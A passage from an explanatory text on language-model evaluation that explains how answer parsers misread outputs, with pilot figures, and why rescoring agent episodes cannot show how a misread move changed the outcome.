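The second parser can be wrong too. In Lyu's pilot study, one permissive parser found an answer where none was stated in 10.0% of the base model's outputs and 4.2% of the trained model's. In another pilot, Lyu's stricter fixed parser showed a loss of 19 points for a trained Llama model, mainly because the model's answers now appeared in places that the parser didn't search. Among the outputs that the parser could read, the trained model was 75.5% accurate and the base model 73.8%. Someone therefore needs to read a sample of the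 outputs on which the parsers disagree, and of those in which neither finds an answer.

Rescoring has a further limit for agents. A second parser can show that the first one misread "stand" as "hit" on the third turn, but the saved episode contains only what happened after the hit. Finding out how much the mistake affected the result requires running the episode again from that turn.
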